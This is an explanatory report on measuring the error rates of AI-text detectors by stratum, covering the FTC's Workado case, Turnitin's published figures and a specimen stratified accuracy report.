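Detector error is very unlikely to explain the gap between .com and .edu web pages. Open Pangram flagged about 1.1% of .com pages and 0.5% of .edu pages from 2021, far too few to account for the later gap. TPR would have to differ fifteenfold between the two domains to produce it, which is implausible. The share of .gov pages flagged rose from roughly 0.3% in 2021 to 0.8% in early 2026, but this could be chance, because the 2026 figure represents only about five of 669 pages.

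The overall level is much less certain than the ranking. Using the same model, Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center flagged 10% of English pages in July 2026, and Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Pew chose a threshold that brought its results close to those of Pangram 3.3, a commercial version, and the false positive rate on old pages was only about 1%. That threshold probably also missed more AI text. The studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without their text-extraction step, their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of all English pages. They describe this as consistent with Pew's 10%, but the whole range is above 10%, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

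The gap in estimated AI use between newspaper opinion pieces and other newspaper articles is also fairly reliable, because Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, a false positive rate of 0.1%. But most of the later flags were for "mixed" text, so the opinion writers may have used AI for only parts of their articles.

Russell and colleagues' language comparison has no such control sample, because the older opinion pieces came from English-language national papers. If AI use were 8% in both language groups, an FPR of about 25% on the non-English articles could produce the observed 31%. The company reports FPRs no higher than 0.1% for the languages in the study. But Open Pangram, a related detector, had an FPR of 28.5% on old bilingual pages, which shows that such a detector can fail badly on unfamiliar material. A sample of old Spanish-language local news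 would therefore be worth testing.

Russell and colleagues tested whether machine translation could cause the gap by using GPT-4.1 to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram generally rated the translations as less AI-like than the originals, and translation was far more likely to remove a flag than to add one. Machine-translated human articles are therefore unlikely to account for most of the non-English flags. The result also casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that the gap arises because bilingual newsrooms rely on translation, unless those newsrooms were translating AI-written text.

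**Admissions essays.** False flags can't explain the gap between international and domestic applicants. GPTZero flagged almost nobody in the three admissions cycles before AI use became common, and the study found no evidence that the FPR was higher for international applicants. But the gap would disappear if the TPRs were unequal enough, for example if GPTZero caught 90% of the international applicants who used AI but only 50% of the domestic ones.

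The way the study counts applicants makes such a difference more likely. Each applicant submitted five essays, and the study counted them as an AI user if at least one was flagged. If GPTZero has a 60% chance of catching each AI-written essay, independently of the others, it will catch 60% of the applicants who used AI for one essay and 94% of those who used it for three. International applicants could therefore have a higher flagged share partly because they used AI for more of their essays. Comparing the share of essays flagged would avoid this problem.

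Daniotti and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.964 on code held back from training, but a single AUROC doesn't give the false positive or false negative rate for any country. The true positive rate could vary between countries because developers may use different models, write comments in different languages, or rely more on completing their own code than on generating whole functions. Completions may be harder to detect, since the training examples of AI code were whole functions written from a description, and other detectors have caught several times as many fully AI-written files as partly AI-written ones.

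Such differences could easily produce a ratio of 1.2, so the US ranking above Germany is weak evidence of greater AI use. The gap between the US and China is more likely to be real, but such differences could possibly produce a ratio of 2.6 too. Testing the classifier on old code from each country, and on new code from the models popular there, would show how much of each gap is real. The results would still cover only GitHub, and many Chinese programmers use another platform, Gitee.

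### Estimates from word frequencies

An analyst can also estimate AI use without classifying individual texts. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed a method based on words that models use unusually often, such as "commendable" in reviews of conference papers. They measured how often such words appear in texts known to be human-written and in texts known to be AI-written. They then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched a new collection. If α is the share of AI text, the probability of each sentence is

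(1 − α) × its probability in human text + α × its probability in AI text,

and the estimate is the α that makes the whole collection most probable.

When the method uses only one word, it is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. The word serves as the detector, and its frequency in human text is the FPR. Suppose "notably" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 1% of the sentences in a new collection. The estimated AI share is (1 − 0.1) ÷ (6 − 0.1), or 15%. If the collection consisted of economics papers, and economists already used "notably" in 0.7% of their sentences before AI, the correct estimate would be (1 − 0.7) ÷ (6 − 0.7), or about 6%.

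Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, measured how much this matters in practice. They divided journal abstracts into 234 groups by country and field, took up to 2,000 abstracts from 2020 in each group, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to produce examples of AI text. They then estimated the AI share of abstracts from 2021, when the true share should have been close to zero.

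With one set of word frequencies for all groups, the estimates averaged 4.4% but varied greatly by country and field. They were about 9% for the United States and other mainly English-speaking countries and at most about 1% for Russia. They reached 17% in economics and management, and in the arts, humanities and education, but stayed below 1% in mathematics. An analyst who started in 2025 could not have distinguished these old differences in style from differences in AI use.

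With separate word frequencies for each group, the average estimate for 2021 stayed at 4% to 5%, but the standard deviation across groups fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points. In the 2025 data, the single set of frequencies gave higher estimates of AI use than the separate sets for the United States, Britain and economics, and lower estimates for Russia, Japan and mathematics. The separate sets make comparisons between groups much more reliable, but the remaining 4% to 5% is still error, and the 2025 level is too high unless the analyst subtracts it. Wu and Yao also used only one model to produce the AI examples, so differences between the models that researchers use could bias the results.

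In October 2025, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, restricted review and position papers in computer science, partly because of AI-generated submissions. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) compared the abstracts of these review and position papers with those of other papers, using the word-frequency method with an explicit correction.

On computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, the word-frequency method estimated an AI share of 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. Elazar and Antoniak treated these figures as each group's false positive rate and assumed a true positive rate of 100%. Their corrected estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for other papers. Without the correction, the estimates would be about 32% and 16%, so more than half of the uncorrected gap came from differences that existed before ChatGPT.

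The remaining gap between reviews and other papers could disappear if the method detected all AI use in reviews but only about two thirds of it in other papers. Pangram's results make that less likely, because it flagged none of the older computer science abstracts that Elazar and Antoniak tested, but 20.0% of the newer reviews and 11.4% of the newer other papers. Reviews are concentrated in certain subjects, making up 49% of papers on computers and society but 2% of those on computer vision. That doesn't fully explain the gap, because the estimates for reviews were at least as high as those for other papers within each subject.

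Reviews have a higher rate of AI use, but they are a small part of computer science, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that AI-written papers of other kinds outnumber AI-written reviews by almost six to one. These estimates are based on abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58%, so many authors may have used AI for the abstract but written most of the paper themselves.

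## Writing a report that shows accuracy for each stratum

Anyone who relies on a published error rate needs to know what kind of content it was measured on. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a consumer protection case against a company that had advertised an accuracy figure measured on one kind of text, when its customers mostly submitted another kind.

### The Workado case

Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector to marketers, students and other writers. Until June 2024, it advertised that the detector was 98% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither trained nor tested the detector's model. It used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT.

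The students had published results for academic and non-academic text. The table's figures for research abstracts come from Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, and the FTC took the non-academic figures from the students' other results. The false positive rates (FPRs) are calculated from the rows above them, assuming that there were equal numbers of human and AI texts and that both non-academic figures come from the same test.

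| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| TPR | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| FPR (calculated) | 3.3% | 4.2% |

On these figures, the detector wrongly flagged human text about equally often in both settings, but outside academic writing it missed almost half of the AI text.

The FTC's April 2025 press release called the 53% an "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The comparison is fair for a marketer who only wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy, the use the complaint addressed, but wrong for a teacher, because a coin toss would also flag half of the human essays. If 10% of texts were AI-written, about four in ten of this detector's flags on non-academic text would be wrong, compared with nine in ten for a coin.

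The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, binds only Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order covers any product that detects AI-made or AI-altered content and normally lasts 20 years. Workado may not make a claim about how well such a product works unless the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it each time it makes the claim. The company must keep:

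- its test data and the number of items in each class
- its statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which count the correct and incorrect results for each class
- records of how it kept training and test data apart
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses

It must also email its customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC. The FTC imposed no fine, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

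The order does not require Workado to report results by stratum, state an FPR or publish its evidence. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, asked for independent testing before Workado made any marketing claim, and another group asked that the company disclose its detectors' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests because it considered the evidence requirement sufficient. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's analysis of the proposed order, described a duty to post a statement about the evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, although one clause still refers to it by title.

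Workado could therefore publish a single accuracy figure and still comply, provided that the figure was true of the text its customers submit. The ban on misleading claims may still allow the FTC to object to a high average measured on a different mix of texts, and the records Workado must keep would show what the mix was. How much evidence is enough remains unsettled. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing. Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), another law firm, advises sellers to be clear about a tool's scope.

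### What a stratified report contains

A stratified report gives error rates for each stratum, with enough detail for readers to judge whether the rates apply to their own work.

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Detector version, test date and threshold | An update or a new threshold can change every rate |
| The strata, and the date the testers fixed them | Testers who choose strata after seeing the scores can merge a bad one into a good one |
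| Number and source of human and AI items in each stratum | Old exam essays may not resemble current coursework |
| FPR and TPR for each stratum, with intervals and the definition of a flag | Either rate alone can look good on a useless detector |
| The strata with the highest FPR and the lowest TPR | Readers may otherwise see only the average |
| Items the detector did not score | Leaving out difficult items can lower the error rates |
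| Strata not tested | Readers may take silence for a good result |
| The weights behind any average | A reader with a different mix of work needs to recalculate it |
| The use for which the figures hold | A rate that is acceptable for research may be too high for accusations |

The detector's version matters because the same essay can get different scores depending on when someone submitted it. Turnitin, for example, changed its English model in February 2026 and again in October. It does not rescore old submissions, as its *AI writing detection model* states for a Spanish update in May.

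Definitions can matter even more. Two published figures for Turnitin's detector have almost the same name but differ about tenfold. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* gives a sentence-level "false positive rate" of around 4% for an early version, meaning the share of highlighted sentences that people wrote (one minus the precision). A white paper by Turnitin (2024) gives 0.42% for the first model, meaning the share of human-written sentences that the model flagged.

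An average can be impossible to interpret if the report omits each stratum's weight. One of Sivesind and Winje's detectors, trained on both Wikipedia introductions and research abstracts, had an F1 of 0.997 on Wikipedia, 0.829 on abstracts and 0.993 on the mixed test. Either the mixed test contained very few abstracts or the tests differed in some other way, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the share of abstracts.

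### A specimen report

Suppose a university wants to use a detector's flags to decide when to open a misconduct inquiry. In October 2026, it tests version 4.2 of the detector at a threshold of 0.90, which it set using separate texts. It fixed the strata a month before the test. The human texts come from its archive for 2015 to 2019, with one text per student. Students from each group wrote prompts for four current models, which produced 400 AI texts for each of the first two strata and 300 for each of the next two. The detector and all the numbers are invented.

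| Stratum | Share of submissions | Human texts scored | Human texts not scored | False flags | FPR (95% interval) | TPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, native speakers | 60% | 2,000 | 0 | 4 | 0.2% (0.1–0.5%) | 85% (81–88%) |
| Essays, English learners | 15% | 2,000 | 0 | 8 | 0.4% (0.2–0.8%) | 82% (78–86%) |
| Short answers | 15% | 600 | 52 | 18 | 3.0% (1.8–4.7%) | 55% (49–61%) |
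| Lab reports | 7% | 400 | 0 | 2 | 0.5% (0.1–1.8%) | 50% (44–56%) |
| Essays in French | 3% | 0 | – | – | Not tested | Not tested |

The average FPR for the tested work, weighted by each stratum's share of submissions, is 0.7%, but short answers would produce about two thirds of the false flags. A seller could truthfully advertise "less than 1%", and a university that saw only this figure might use the detector for everything.

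Suppose the university decided in advance to use flags only where the whole FPR interval lies below 1%. Both groups' essays meet this criterion. If the learners' essays had not, the university would have had to stop using the detector on any English essays or treat students differently according to their first language.

Short answers clearly fail, because even the lower end of the interval is above 1%. At a prevalence of 5%, about half of the flags on them would be wrong, compared with about 4% of those on native speakers' essays. The detector gave no score to 52 of the 652 human short answers, so the 3.0% false positive rate doesn't cover the shortest ones.

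Lab reports, by contrast, fail because 400 texts are too few to rule out an FPR of 1.8%, even though their estimated FPR is about as low as that of the learners' essays. A new test with ten false flags in 2,000 reports would meet the rule. Until then, the university should not open inquiries based on flags on lab reports, or on essays in French, for which it has no evidence.

The university can still use the row for short answers to estimate how much AI its students use. If the detector flagged 10% of this year's short answers, the corrected estimate would be (10 − 3) ÷ (55 − 3), or about 13%. The two ends of the FPR interval give estimates of 11% and 15%. That estimate may be good enough to decide whether to redesign the assignments, even though the flags are too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

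### From face analysis to model cards

This kind of reporting became prominent through research on face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries to test three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. IBM's program was 87.9% accurate overall, but its error rate was 0.3% for men with lighter skin and 34.7% for women with darker skin. Neither the overall figure nor separate averages for sex and skin type would have fully revealed this gap.

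Publishing the breakdown by group seems to have put pressure on the three companies that the study named, although the evidence does not come from a controlled experiment. In a follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had cut their error rates for women with darker skin, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not covered still had error rates above 20% for that group.

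Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues turned the practice into a general format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and lists its intended uses, test data and performance measures. It also gives results for relevant groups and conditions, separately and in combination.

A model card can be incomplete. Sivesind and Winje's model card gives the academic detectors' results only on the kind of text those detectors were trained on, though they labeled those results "in-domain". Workado's advertisements repeated a 98% figure without any such qualification.

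### What sellers publish

The best of Turnitin's documents for this purpose is its 2024 white paper. In it, Turnitin rejects accuracy as a measure because it depends too heavily on the test set, and instead gives the FPR and the TPR, with several breakdowns. These are the results for AIW-2, its main model at the time:

| Test documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student papers from before 2019 | 719,877 | FPR 0.51% |
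| Essays by native speakers of English | About 9,000 with the next row | FPR 0.87% |
| Essays by English learners | See above | FPR 0.86% |
| Mixed collection for measuring TPR | 2,970 | TPR 91.2% |
| AI text altered by AI paraphrasing tools | 1,768 | TPR 78.3% |
| Text generated by GPT-4 | 7,610 | TPR 76.8% |
| Text generated by Llama 2 | 6,649 | TPR 99.2% |
| Text generated by Gemini Pro 1.0 | 3,550 | TPR 87.3% |

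The breakdown by generator is useful because a university whose students mainly used GPT-4 would have overestimated the TPR if it had relied on the 91.2%. The comparison of native speakers and learners is encouraging but less precise than it looks. The white paper doesn't give each group's size, but if the groups were equal in size, the result would be compatible with a true gap of about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. In a post about the first version of its test, Turnitin described most of the learners' texts as similar to secondary-school essays and said it had no comparable collection of full-length university work. A university therefore can't assume that the groups' rates would also match on its own students' dissertations.

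The white paper also doesn't show which subjects the false flags in the large archive came from. An FPR of 0.51% on 719,877 papers means about 3,670 false flags. If one subject supplied 1% of the papers, its FPR could be anywhere from zero to 51%. A rate near 51% is very unlikely, but Turnitin could rule it out by publishing the counts by subject.

Turnitin's current FAQ for English covers a newer model and gives customers fewer figures. Turnitin states an FPR of less than 1%, which it checks on more than 700,000 old papers before each update. The FAQ explains the 300-word minimum and says that Turnitin shows no score when it labels less than 20% of a document as AI. It also lists the generators Turnitin says it can detect, the newest of which date from March 2026. But it gives no TPR, intervals, or rates by subject or writer group. It addresses bias by describing the variety of the training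 data, which may make error rates more equal but doesn't show that they are.

Turnitin's main result is the percentage of a document that is AI text, so its customers need to know how far that percentage can be wrong. Turnitin warns that a document it scores at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study by Lucky Atamhenwan, who ran 81 essays through Turnitin. The results suggest that detectors may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. A stratified report could show these errors by comparing the true and reported percentages for documents with different amounts of AI text.

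Pangram's published case studies include large samples, but the two that Emily Bender criticized each report only one kind of error. Pangram also publishes false positive rates by language. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai all list the languages they support. These lists help customers avoid unsuitable material but do not show how often a detector errs in a supported language. Outside researchers have provided some of the most useful comparisons by genre and length for all three companies' detectors.

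### Official guidance

General advice from regulators and standards bodies could apply to detectors. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that developers pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets representative of the expected use, and document how they tested. It mentions reporting results separately for different segments of the data as an option. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), an international technical specification, covers how to measure the performance of classifiers in general. Neither document specifies which strata a detector's seller should report.

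The European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for systems it classes as high-risk to state their accuracy and, when appropriate, their performance for the specific groups on which customers will use them. The high-risk list includes systems for detecting prohibited behavior by students during tests, but it is less clear whether this covers a detector that checks coursework. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so sellers should check when they take effect.

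In Britain, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents exam boards, advises schools to use detectors only as one part of judging whether work is authentic. The guidance covers how teachers use a result and sets no standard for the error rates that sellers publish. A university that wants a stratified report will probably have to require one in its contract.

### Objections to detailed reports

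Small strata give noisy figures. Suppose a tester divides human-written texts into 20 strata of 200 each, and the true FPR is 0.5% in every stratum. The chance that at least one stratum will show an FPR of 2% or more is still about 30%. A newspaper that reported only the worst stratum could make a fair detector look biased.

The tester should deal with this noise by reporting intervals and counts, and by repeating the test on any stratum that looks bad. Averaging across strata hides the uncertainty about each one without removing it. Testers who merge similar strata, or use a hierarchical model as Visokay and colleagues did, should also publish the raw counts. Large sellers have much less reason to worry about noise. Turnitin could split its archive into 100 equal strata of about 7,200 papers each, and an FPR of 0.5% in one of them would have a margin of error of less than 0.2 percentage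 points.

Sellers also worry that publishing details will help people evade detection, which is why Turnitin won't name the paraphrasing tools it detects. This concern is somewhat justified for TPRs, because a student who learned that a detector misses most text from one tool could switch to it. There is very little justification for withholding FPRs, because knowing that a detector wrongly flags 3% of human short answers doesn't tell a student how to disguise an AI-written one.

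A seller can therefore publish the FPR for every stratum and give TPRs by broad category, without naming tools. Customers and independent auditors could see the full results under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy protects a detector less when anyone can test their own text on it, and Turnitin already publishes a list of generators, so students can see which new models are missing.

Reporting accuracy by writer group raises a privacy problem because someone has to know which writers are, for example, autistic or learning English. Only the writers in the test sample need to disclose this, and they can be volunteers. Even so, if a department has three students with a disability and the published report shows one false flag among them, classmates may guess whose it was. The tester should merge or withhold such small groups and list them as not tested. Strata such as genre, length and language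 don't require writers to disclose anything personal, so privacy is no reason to leave them out.

A short summary that gives the range is better than the average for busy readers who want one number. For the specimen, the university could write: "On tested work, the detector wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 3.0% of human texts, depending on the kind. Short answers had the highest rate. We did not test work in French." Readers who need more detail can consult the table.

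Sometimes one FPR and one TPR are enough. An exam board might use a detector only on answers to one question, written under the same conditions by candidates like those in the detector's test set. It should still check the main writer groups, but if their rates are similar and the intervals are narrow, combining them loses little information. An average is also enough for a decision that depends only on the total number of flags, such as how many staff a journal needs to review them, if the mix of submissions matches the test set. A developer can also compare two averages on the same test set to see whether an update has made a detector worse overall, although a better result in one stratum could offset a worse result in another.
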